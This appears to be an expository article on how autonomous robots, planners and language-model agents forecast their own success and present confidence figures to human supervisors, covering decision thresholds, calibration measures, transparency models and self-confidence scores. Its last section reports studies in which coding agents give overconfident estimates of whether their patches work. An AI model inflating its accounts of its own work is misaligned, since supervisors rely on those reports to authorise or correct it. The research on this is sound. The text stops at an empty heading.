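# Communicating projected outcomes and confidence intervals to human supervisors of autonomous systems

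## What a supervisor has to decide and what a forecast must tell them

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal set by a person. That person often stays on as the supervisor, who authorises and watches the task and can override the system, but does not do the task by hand. Supervisors can seldom see clearly what goes on inside the machine, so designers have looked for ways to make these systems forecast their own performance and display the forecast. This work draws on human factors research, robotics and statistics, and covers both how to compute an accurate forecast and how people understand and act on one.

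### Four statements about one delivery

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a deliberately simple case. An autonomous truck has to deliver doughnuts to a customer across a road network where a motorcycle gang will steal the load if it catches the truck. Unattended ground sensors give some evidence of where the gang is, but nobody knows exactly. The truck's software picks each turn. Some routes take longer but let the truck locate the gang first, while quicker routes leave the gang's position uncertain and raise the risk of capture. A human dispatcher monitors the truck but does not know the software in detail and cannot steer. Before the truck leaves, the dispatcher can decide whether to proceed or abort.

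Suppose the dispatcher's screen shows four lines (the numbers are invented for illustration):

- The truck will arrive in 24 minutes.
- The chance that it arrives within 30 minutes with its load intact is 0.85.
- There is a 90% chance that the arrival time will fall between 18 and 32 minutes.
- The truck met the same standard on 41 of its last 50 runs.

The first line is a projected outcome, a statement of what will result if the truck carries out its plan. A projected outcome could also be about fuel used or doughnuts damaged. The dispatcher can't tell from this line alone how far off it might be.

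The second is a success probability, the chance that the task will meet a defined standard, and it means little to a dispatcher who doesn't know the standard. Israelsen and colleagues make the standard an explicit input supplied by the person judging the system, who might be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner or a city official. The standards the researchers suggest include delivery time, the fraction of doughnuts damaged and the number of police tickets. If the deadline is shortened from 30 minutes to 25, the 0.85 drops, though nothing about the truck has changed. The probability also counts a truck that arrives a minute late the same as one that loses its whole load to the gang.

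The interval in the third line restores some of that detail, at least for arrival time. It is a range for the next run, and a range for the truck's long-run average time would be narrower.

The last line is a reliability record. Its 82% is an average over past runs, on quiet nights and bad ones. If half the sensors fail this evening, the record stays at 82%, while a well-made success probability should fall. The record's advantage is that it counts actual outcomes, whereas the probability may come from a model that relies on assumptions. The truck's designers would have modelled the gang's typical behaviour, for instance, but Israelsen and colleagues note that the designers might never have considered how unusual weather affects the sensors.

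A fifth term, system confidence, is the system's estimate of the chance that its advice or action is correct in a particular case. It overlaps with the success probability. For a truck whose advice is "go", the two are nearly the same. A program that labels objects in a photograph has a confidence in each label but no success probability, because it has no plan that could succeed or fail.

### When to authorise

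Let B be the value of a successful run and C the cost of a failed one, both measured against leaving the truck in the depot. If p is the success probability, authorising the run is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)C,

and holding the truck is worth zero. The dispatcher should therefore authorise when p is greater than C/(B + C). With B = 10 and C = 40 the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8.

At the displayed success probability of 0.85, the run appears to be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5. If runs displayed at 0.85 succeed only 70% of the time, the true value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. The dispatcher then applies the rule correctly but still loses 5 per run on average, because the displayed probability is too high.

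Medicine has used the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the version that Pauker and Kassirer derived for physicians deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Under this rule, a physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same fraction as above, with H in place of C. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied the same reasoning to a program's own choices. His LookOut system read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and opened the calendar only if that probability was high enough.

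In both versions, B and C are differences between acting and not acting, so they change if holding the truck costs money, as it usually does. Suppose a cancelled order costs the bakery 5 in refunds, whatever would have happened on the road. Success is then worth 15 more than holding, failure costs 35 more than holding, and the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

The threshold also depends on the cargo. Israelsen and colleagues observe that a truck is as likely to deliver medical supplies successfully as doughnuts, since the load does not change the difficulty of the drive. But if a successful delivery of medicine is worth 60 and a failure still loses 40, the threshold falls to 0.4. A system can compute p, but a person has to supply B and C. A bare "go" or "no go" on the screen depends on values that a designer chose in advance, perhaps for a different cargo.

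Many supervisors can also check before deciding. Horvitz let his program ask the user before acting, and found that this replaces the single threshold with two: do nothing below the lower one, ask in between, and act above the upper one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives physicians the same structure, with a diagnostic test in the middle band. Suppose the dispatcher can spend 5 on a road survey that reveals for certain whether the run would succeed. With B = 10, C = 40 and holding worth 0, the survey is better than holding when p is above 0.5 and better than immediate departure when p is below 0.875. A displayed 0.85 now leads to a survey. Even if the true rate is 0.7, the survey gains 2 on average, whereas immediate departure would lose 5. Real checks are imperfect, which narrows the middle band, but they still protect against this kind of overconfident forecast.

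The rule does not fully describe how people decide. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that physicians' actual thresholds often differ greatly from the calculated ones, among other reasons because people do not reliably maximise expected value and may weigh harms more heavily than benefits. A dispatcher who gives a lost load double weight has a threshold of 80/90, or about 0.89, so refusing at 0.85 is consistent with that weighting. A refusal above the calculated threshold is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor has misread the display. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, which would happen here if someone discounted C for the chance that the gang never appears and then multiplied it by a failure probability that already includes that chance.

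### Calibration and discrimination

The gap between 0.85 and 0.7 is a failure of calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well the stated probabilities separate runs that succeed from runs that fail, whatever their exact values. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls the two properties "fully orthogonal". The table shows why, using two systems that forecast the same ten runs, seven of which succeed.

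| | Seven runs that succeed | Three runs that fail | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Brier score | Total return at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 each | 0.70 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 (all refused) |
| System B | 0.95 each | 0.85 each | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.22 | −50 (all authorised) |

System A is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing between runs. System B puts every success above every failure, yet its figures are so inflated that the dispatcher authorises all ten runs and loses 50. (Ten runs are far too few to establish calibration in practice. A truck with a true rate of 0.5 would succeed seven or more times in ten about once in every six tries.)

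The three measures in the table have short definitions:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE):** group the forecasts into bins by stated probability, take the gap between average forecast and observed success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher figure than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than random order.
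- **Brier score:** the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that lower is better.

Each of these measures can mislead. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a forecaster can push its ECE towards zero by stating the overall success rate every time. System A does this. ECE also depends on how the forecasts are binned. Putting all of System B's forecasts into one bin from 0.8 to 1 lowers its ECE from 0.29 to 0.22. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), it decomposes into calibration, resolution (how far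 success rates differ between groups of forecasts) and the uncertainty of the outcomes. Because it combines these, it gives almost the same score to two systems with opposite faults.

Researchers disagree about which property should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* considers AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't show whether the numbers mean anything. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because language models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale. For the dispatcher, who compares one displayed number with one threshold, calibration comes first, and it matters most near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, stating 0.99 when the figure should be 0.90 changes no decision. A designer has reason to prefer AUROC, because someone with enough past runs can relabel System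 B's figures, turning 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0, and the dispatcher would then earn 70, while no relabelling would help with System A.

### Accepting, refusing and trusting

When a system gives advice and a person accepts or refuses it, four results are possible. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) describe them using signal detection theory, the standard analysis of how well people distinguish a signal from noise.

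| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Hit | Disuse (a miss) |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse (a false alarm) | Correct rejection |

They add a further case, in which the supervisor rightly overrides a bad plan and replaces it with another bad one.

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley, who used misuse to mean over-reliance on automation, including failures to monitor it. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation*. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A third term, abuse, refers to deploying a system where it does not belong, which is usually not the supervisor's decision.

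A plain tally of right and wrong decisions can rank two supervisors in the wrong order, because at B = 10 and C = 40 one misuse loses as much as four disuses. If the truck's 0.85 is well calibrated, 15 of every 100 authorised runs will fail, and counting by outcome would label those runs misuses even though the dispatcher followed the rule exactly. Disuse is harder to detect, because a dispatcher who holds the truck never learns whether the run would have succeeded and so cannot tell disuse from correct rejection. Experimenters who know the right answer in advance can count all four kinds of result.

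Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other influences on reliance, such as saving time and reducing workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they distrust.

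A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of the supervisor's decisions. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, argue that designers should aim at behaviour, such as whether the supervisor approves a plan, asks for a new one or switches to manual control. Frequent reliance alone does not meet the stricter definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, because someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well on average without showing any ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

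Lee and See also discuss the calibration of trust, meaning the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. A supervisor's trust can be poorly calibrated even when the system's stated probabilities are excellent.

### The SAT model

Chen and colleagues, mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which describes what a display should contain. Transparency here means how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model borrows its structure from Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends them, and then projects what will happen next.

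Level 1 of the SAT model covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the truck, these are its position, the customer's address and its intended route. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the actions and the constraints on them. The truck, for example, is taking a longer route because a sensor detected the gang near the bridge. Level 3 covers the agent's projections, including the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty in those predictions. The projected outcome, success probability and interval on the dispatcher's screen all belong to Level 3. The reliability record fits the model less neatly. The closest match in the 2014 report is Lee's proposal, cited by Chen and colleagues, that operators should see a system's purpose, process and performance together with their history.

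Endsley's levels build on one another, but *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later restatement of the SAT model, describes the SAT levels as independent. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, Levels 1 and 3, to decide well enough. Each added item gives the operator more to read and should increase workload, although a system that calculates the chance of success takes over some of that work.

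Chen and colleagues also do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A display that reveals that a system is unreliable should lower the operator's trust in it. This assumes that the displayed figures are accurate, but the levels do not guarantee that, because they sort information by its content. A screen that shows 0.85 for a run with a true rate of 0.7 still provides Level 3 information.

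## How robots and planning systems compute a forecast of their own outcomes

A figure such as the truck's 0.85 can come from simulation. If a system plans with a model of its world, it can run its plan through that model many times, varying the chance events, and record the outcomes. One batch of runs can supply most of the figures on the dispatcher's screen. The average arrival time is the projected outcome, and the share of runs in which the truck arrives in time with its load intact is the success probability. The range that holds the middle 90% of arrival times is the prediction interval for the next trip.

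### Planning with a model of the world

Many planning systems treat their task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a transition model and a reward. In the doughnut delivery problem of Israelsen and colleagues, a state is the position of the truck and the gang, and the actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. In some of their experiments, the truck reaches the junction it chose 70% of the time and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one. The reward is a score for each step, such as −100 while the truck is on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches it and 1,000 for reaching the customer. "Markov" means that the next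 state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a solver is an algorithm that looks for a policy with a high expected total reward. The solver value iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly updating its estimates for every state and action, which becomes slow in large problems. On a map with 45 junctions, the truck and the gang can occupy 2,025 combinations of positions, and each further vehicle multiplies that number by 45. Monte Carlo tree search is quicker because it explores only states that the truck could reach from its current state, up to a chosen number of moves ahead, but the policy it finds usually only approximates the best one.

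The solver already estimates an expected total reward, but this average makes a poor forecast for a supervisor. When Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 deliveries on a typical map, the rewards fell into two clusters, one for safe arrivals and one for captures, and the average described neither. Captures were slightly more common because the map was hard, even though the truck followed the best possible policy. Designers can also rescale the rewards without changing how the truck drives, so the average has no fixed meaning.

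### Five factors

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework for turning what goes on inside a planning system into a report on its competence. Earlier schemes relied on experts to write in a confidence value for each scenario. As *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains, FaMSeC instead has the system generate the values from information it already holds. The framework goes back to the 2010s, and *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes an early version. Its five factors correspond to five questions about the system:

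- Alignment with user intent: has it translated what the user wants into the right task?
- Model and data validity: is its model close enough to the real world?
- Solver quality: are the solver's approximations good enough for this task?
- Expected outcome assessment: will the resulting policy lead to acceptable results?
- Historical performance and experience: what do past attempts at similar tasks suggest?

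Israelsen and colleagues work out full calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality only.

### From ten runs to a phrase

Outcome assessment compares the simulated results with a standard. Let z be the result of one run, such as its total reward, and let z* be the lowest result the user would accept. The calculation needs two averages over all the runs:

UPM = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as zero

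LPM = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as zero

UPM stands for upper partial moment and LPM for lower partial moment. They measure how far runs exceed the standard and how far they fall short of it. Israelsen and colleagues took the ratio of the two from finance, where analysts use it to judge investments. They had also considered cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account in which losses weigh more than gains, but it requires curves that are hard to estimate for each user. To get a score between −1 and 1, they transform the ratio:

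I_O = 2 / (1 + exp(−k log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

The constant k sets how steeply the score changes around zero. At k = 1, the score is the average result minus z*, divided by the results' average distance from z*, so it is positive whenever the average result exceeds z*.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) applied this to a simulated robot crossing a grid. Debris can knock the robot off course, and falling into a crater ends the mission. The robot loses 1 point for each move and 100 for falling into a crater, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. It ran 100 simulations of its policy for each grid layout, and the researchers set the threshold z* at 0.

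Ten invented runs are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that eight reach the goal, in 30 to 40 moves, and score 70, 70, 68, 68, 66, 66, 64 and 60. Two end in craters, after 10 and 18 moves, and score −110 and −118. The gains add up to 532, so UPM is 53.2. The losses add up to 228, so LPM is 22.8. With k = 1 the score is (53.2 − 22.8)/(53.2 + 22.8) = 30.4/76, or 0.4. (The transformation printed by Conlon and colleagues reaches only half of the range from −1 to 1, apparently through a misprint, so this calculation follows Israelsen and colleagues.)

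Conlon and colleagues then convert the score to a word. The right-hand column below, which is not theirs, gives the matching success probability in the special case where every success gains as much as every failure loses.

| Score | Word shown | Success probability if gains and losses are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.75 | very bad | 0 to 12.5% |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | bad | 12.5% to 37.5% |
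| −0.25 to 0.25 | fair | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | good | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| 0.75 to 1 | very good | 87.5% to 100% |

A score of 0.4 is "good", so the person working with the robot would read: "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

### What the score and the word leave out

The same ten runs give a success probability of 0.8, which a supervisor can't work out from the score of 0.4. A second robot might always reach the goal but often get lost on the way. In four runs it takes 30 moves and scores 70, and in six it takes 120 moves and scores −20. Its gains are 280 and its losses 120, which again gives 0.4 and "good confidence". The first robot destroys itself in a fifth of its runs, while the second never does but is late in more than half. A supervisor who can tolerate delay but not the loss of a robot would want to know which of these robots the score describes.

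Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A moderately positive score could mean likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or likely small losses with a remote chance of a large gain. In one of their examples, a system is equally likely to score −5 or 25 against a threshold of 0, and its outcome score is about 0.67. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they suggest replacing the two averages with the probabilities of landing above and below the threshold. The result, known as the Omega ratio, is the odds of success. In this example, the ratio would be 1 and the outcome score would be 0.

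If no simulated run falls below the threshold, LPM is zero and the score is exactly 1, whether the runs beat the threshold barely or by a wide margin. The score can also reach 1 by chance. A robot that falls into a crater on 2% of its runs has about a 13% chance of completing 100 simulations without falling into one.

Converting the score to a word removes more information. If gains and losses are equal in size, "good" covers success probabilities from 62.5% to 87.5%, so a dispatcher who should authorise only above 80% cannot tell whether to proceed. The explanations attached to the words can also be wrong. Conlon and colleagues describe "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations. But if the run that scored 60 had instead ended in a crater at −112, the score would drop to 0.16 and the word to "fair", even though seven of the ten runs would still succeed.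 The supervisor can therefore be given a false statement about probability even when the score is computed correctly and the supervisor reads the explanation as written.

### Who sets the threshold

Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0 for their experiment and note that a user would choose it in real operations. The choice matters a great deal. Here are the same ten runs scored against five thresholds. Each threshold is in effect a deadline, because every move subtracts a point.

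| Threshold | Equivalent deadline | Runs that meet it | Score | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 150 moves | 8 | 0.76 | very good |
| 0 | 100 moves | 8 | 0.40 | good |
| 20 | 80 moves | 8 | 0.16 | fair |
| 50 | 50 moves | 8 | −0.43 | bad |
| 65 | 35 moves | 6 | −0.91 | very bad |

The robot, the grid and the simulations are identical in every row. In the first four rows, the number of successful runs is also the same, because the eight runs that arrive all do so within 40 moves. The reported word still falls from "very good" to "bad" because the score depends on the size of each run's margin. Two supervisors with different deadlines could correctly receive opposite reports about the same robot, and neither could interpret the other's report without knowing its threshold.

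When a threshold is set in reward points, the designer of the reward function also makes part of the decision. In the truck problem, the truck earns 1,000 points for arriving and loses 100 for each step on the road, so a threshold of 0 means it must arrive uncaught within ten steps. If the designer halves the penalty for each step, the same threshold allows twenty steps. A dispatcher who never sees the reward function is unlikely to know this. Israelsen and colleagues concede that ensuring that the people who set the standard know enough to do so without bias could be a major undertaking.

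One remedy is to let the supervisor rank outcomes instead of choosing points. Israelsen and colleagues describe a version called generalised outcome assessment, which sorts results into ordered classes numbered from worst to best. With P(z) as the share of runs in class z, the ratio becomes:

[sum over z ≥ z* of (z − z* + 1)P(z)] / [sum over z < z* of (z* − z)P(z)]

Suppose class 1 is a lost load, class 2 a late arrival, class 3 an arrival on time and class 4 an early one, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. If the dispatcher will accept class 3 or better, the ratio is 1.1/0.3 and the score is 0.57. A dispatcher can understand this standard without knowing about rewards. But the formula treats the classes as evenly spaced, so a lost load counts as only twice as bad as a late arrival. A system could also report a separate score for each kind of outcome, which would keep the risk of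 capture separate from the risk of delay.

### Checking the planner

Outcome assessment takes the policy as given, so a poor result may mean that the task is hard or that the solver did a bad job. Israelsen and colleagues show this on a road map with several escape routes, where a fully computed policy receives high confidence. When they stopped the solver before it had finished, every simulated run ended below zero and the outcome score was −1. That forecast was correct for the unfinished policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the score might cancel the delivery as too dangerous when the solver just needed more time.

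Solver quality is meant to distinguish these cases. Ideally it would compare the truck's policy with the best possible one, but that policy is unavailable, since otherwise the truck would already be using it. Israelsen and colleagues instead use a trusted solver, which has more time, memory or processing power than the truck has. The trusted solver works through a set of training tasks in advance. A statistical model then learns to predict the rewards the trusted solver would have obtained on a new task from that task's features. In their demonstration, they trained two small neural networks on 341 random road maps, using only the number of junctions and the probability that the truck moves as intended.

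The truck then simulates its own policy and compares its rewards with the prediction. Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of the truck's rewards (c for the candidate solver), and μ_t and σ_t those predicted for the trusted solver. The gap between the two distributions is the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two bell curves,

H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²)))

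H does not show which solver is better, or whether the gap is large by the standards of the task. The next two steps add this information:

f = |μ_c − μ_t| / (r_H − r_L)

M_S = sign(μ_c − μ_t) × √f × H

Here r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in the training data. The final score is

I_S = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M_S))

It runs from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning that the truck's solver is about as good as the trusted one. (The published formulas subtract the means in the opposite order and divide M_S by 5. Both contradict the accompanying text, in which a better solver scores above 1 and the score levels off as M_S approaches 1 or −1, so both are corrected here.)

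The ten grid runs have a mean reward of about 30 and a standard deviation of about 72. Suppose a trusted solver has a predicted mean of 60 and a predicted standard deviation of 30, and rewards in training covered a range of 300 points. Then H is 0.43, f is 0.1 and M_S is −0.137, which gives a solver quality of 0.67. The robot's planner is noticeably worse than the trusted one, so some of the crater falls may be avoidable.

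This score also depends on choices a supervisor doesn't see. In a synthetic example from Israelsen and colleagues, the same pair of solvers scores 0.667 when the range of training rewards is 5, and 0.002 when it is 0.05. If the two means are equal, f is zero and the score is 1, even if one solver causes far more disasters and offsets them with better successes. The bell-curve assumption also fits badly when rewards fall into two clusters, as they do for the truck. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be unrealistic but find that it often captures enough.

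The experiments show why it is useful to check the solver on each task. On a map with 13 junctions, tree search that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, where the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, only depths of 22 and 28 came close, and depths of 7 and 10 did very badly. A truck that performed well in a small town could therefore plan poorly in a larger one. Looking further ahead did not always help, though, since looking one move ahead scored 0.83, better than looking 4 to 19 moves ahead. This may be because the solvers with those greater depths detected enough danger to make the truck loiter, which lost points.

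A supervisor therefore needs both scores, but they are hard to combine because the neutral value is 0 for outcome assessment and 1 for solver quality, so 0.67 is a good result for the first and a poor one for the second. Israelsen and colleagues suggest listing all the factors or reporting the worst one. For the grid robot, reporting the lower score would identify the outcome (0.4) as the weak point, even though only the solver quality (0.67) is below its neutral value.

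### Wrong models and unfamiliar places

Both scores rest on simulations inside the system's own model. If the model is wrong, the forecast can be wrong even when its stated confidence is high, and small errors compound over a long task. Suppose each of 20 steps carries a 1% risk of capture in the model but a 3% risk on the road. The simulated success rate is 82% and the real one is 54%. Running a million simulations instead of a hundred would only make the 82% estimate more precise. Planning can make the error worse, because the solver looks for the route that scores best in the model, and that route may score best because the model underestimates its danger.

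Israelsen and colleagues describe a gang that responds to high fuel prices by waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape, instead of chasing. If the designers had modelled only a chasing gang, the truck would be confident about exactly those places. Solver quality would not reveal the problem, because the trusted solver plans with the same model. Their calculations also assume that the truck's perception is accurate, so a faulty sensor might not lower either score. They conclude that a system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

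An encouraging result in their paper has the same weakness. They plotted the two scores for each of the 341 road maps with the result of one delivery, and deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high. But they drew each result from the simulated rewards, so the plot supports the formulas and provides no evidence about real roads. Checking a forecast against reality requires comparing it with actual outcomes, for instance using the Brier score.

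The model and data validity factor is meant to detect a wrong model. One approach is to record what happens on real runs and calculate how probable those events were under the model. This requires records, which a truck on its first delivery in a new town does not have. The calculation is also hard when the transition model is a neural network or a simulator instead of an explicit table of probabilities. In later work, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir combined outcome assessment with a measure of surprise that prompts a robot to reassess itself during a task.

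A robot can also test whether its surroundings are familiar before it makes any forecast. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, convert each camera image into a list of numbers and find the closest match among places the robot has already seen. If d is the distance to that match, the probability that the place is known is exp(−d²/S²). They set the constant S using a large collection of photographs, so that a typical image and its nearest neighbour get a probability of about 0.5. The probability drops to about 0.06 at twice that distance. If it falls below a preset level, the robot makes no claim about its competence and asks a person.

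The method was tested on recorded images from a robot that drove through an office building and had to find people. The robot started with no knowledge and asked for feedback in the first corridor, where a person judged it competent because people there stood upright in plain view. It applied that judgement to the other corridors without asking again. In a laboratory room it asked once more, and the person judged it not competent because desks and chairs hid the people sitting there. On a second trip along the same route, it needed no help. The test covered only one building. A similarity test based on images can also miss changes that are not visible, such as a gang's new habits, and the method relies on the person knowing how well the robot is doing.

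### The unfinished factors and newer methods

In the 2025 revision of Israelsen and colleagues' paper, three factors still lacked a full implementation: model and data validity, alignment with user intent, and historical performance and experience. The methods already described partly address model validity. For alignment, researchers can adapt existing techniques that infer a person's preferences and compare them with the system's reward function. It is much harder to tell whether the model leaves out something the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues knew of no technique for this. For historical performance, they propose ideas but no formulas. One idea is to let a truck adjust its confidence using another truck's experience. A truck with a poor record on a particular road network should report lower confidence there even when its simulations look good.

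*DreamLedger* (2026), which cites FaMSeC, uses the results of actual execution to judge where a robot should refuse its world model's predictions.

Many newer robots have no explicit model to simulate. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It assigns probabilities to its possible actions, but *CalVLA* (2026) points out that these do not necessarily predict whether the task will succeed, and that a robot can keep issuing high-probability actions after it has missed its grasp. A high probability may mean only that the network rates one next movement well above the alternatives.

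*VLAConf* (2026) learns from examples to estimate the probability of success, without changing the robot's own network. It uses successful demonstrations to learn what a normal run looks like, then uses a small set of completed runs, labelled as successes or failures, to convert what it has learned into a probability. It can make a forecast from the first camera image or update its estimate as the run proceeds. *CalVLA* instead retrains the network so that its action probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, so adding the forecast may also change how well the robot performs.

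In the 500 trials of *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the gap in confidence between successes and failures tended to be widest about halfway through the task, but a supervisor deciding whether to authorise a run needs the estimate before it starts. Simulation has an advantage for that decision because it can forecast a task the robot has never attempted, provided that its model is right, whereas a learned estimate depends on labelled runs that resemble the task.

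## How well language-model agents predict their own success

A software agent built on a large language model works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far, writes an action such as a shell command or a file edit, reads the result, and writes the next action. It has no transition model like the doughnut truck's, so it can't simulate its plan a hundred times in advance and count the successes. It could attempt the real task, such as fixing a bug, a hundred times instead, but that would be expensive, and someone would still have to find out which of the hundred edited programs work. The truck's simulation doesn't need this check because each run ends in either an arrival or a capture.

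Researchers therefore get a probability of success in other ways. They can ask the model for one. They can derive one from the probabilities the model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. Or they can train a second model to estimate it from a record of the agent's steps.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) includes two prompts for judging whether a customer-service agent completed its task, one that asks the model to state its confidence and one that lets researchers read it from the model's output probabilities. The first asks for a yes or no and a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that this answer is right, so "no" with 0.7 means a 0.3 chance of success. The second asks for a single word, TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers take the probability that the model placed on TRUE.

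Token probabilities are also available for everything the agent wrote while it worked. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a simple method that averages these probabilities over the run and uses a fitted curve to convert the average to a probability of success. The average excludes the final step, in which the agent submits its work, because that step contains nothing about the solution. A high average means the text was predictable, but a routine fix for the wrong problem can also be very predictable.

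### Estimates before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents directly to estimate the chance of success. Three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems in which a typical solution changes 107 lines across four files. A separate agent running the same model then made the estimate. It could read the code but not run the tests.

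Before the work, the estimating agent had the task description and the original code. After the work, it also had the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). In another version, the agent was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
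| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Every mean estimate is far above the true rate, and the gap is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a working patch is worth 10 to an engineer and a broken one is worth −10, so that accepting a patch is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above 50%. The expected value of accepting a patch is 4.6 at GPT's average estimate of 73%, but −3 at the true rate of 35%.

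The models were also more prone to overconfidence than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%. Asking several models wouldn't have exposed the overconfidence. Before starting work, all three predicted the same result for 87% of the tasks, and the shared prediction was correct in only 13% of those cases.

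The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures, and no AUROC in the table exceeds 0.64. For all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better at this than estimates made after it, although they used less information. None of these differences is statistically significant, and Gemini had only 22 successes, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking patch distracts the agent from how hard the task was. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an internal key would be hard to guess. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

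In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both overestimated the average chance that patches would succeed, whether the patches were their own or the other model's. GPT estimated 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's, so a bias towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

### Estimates during the work

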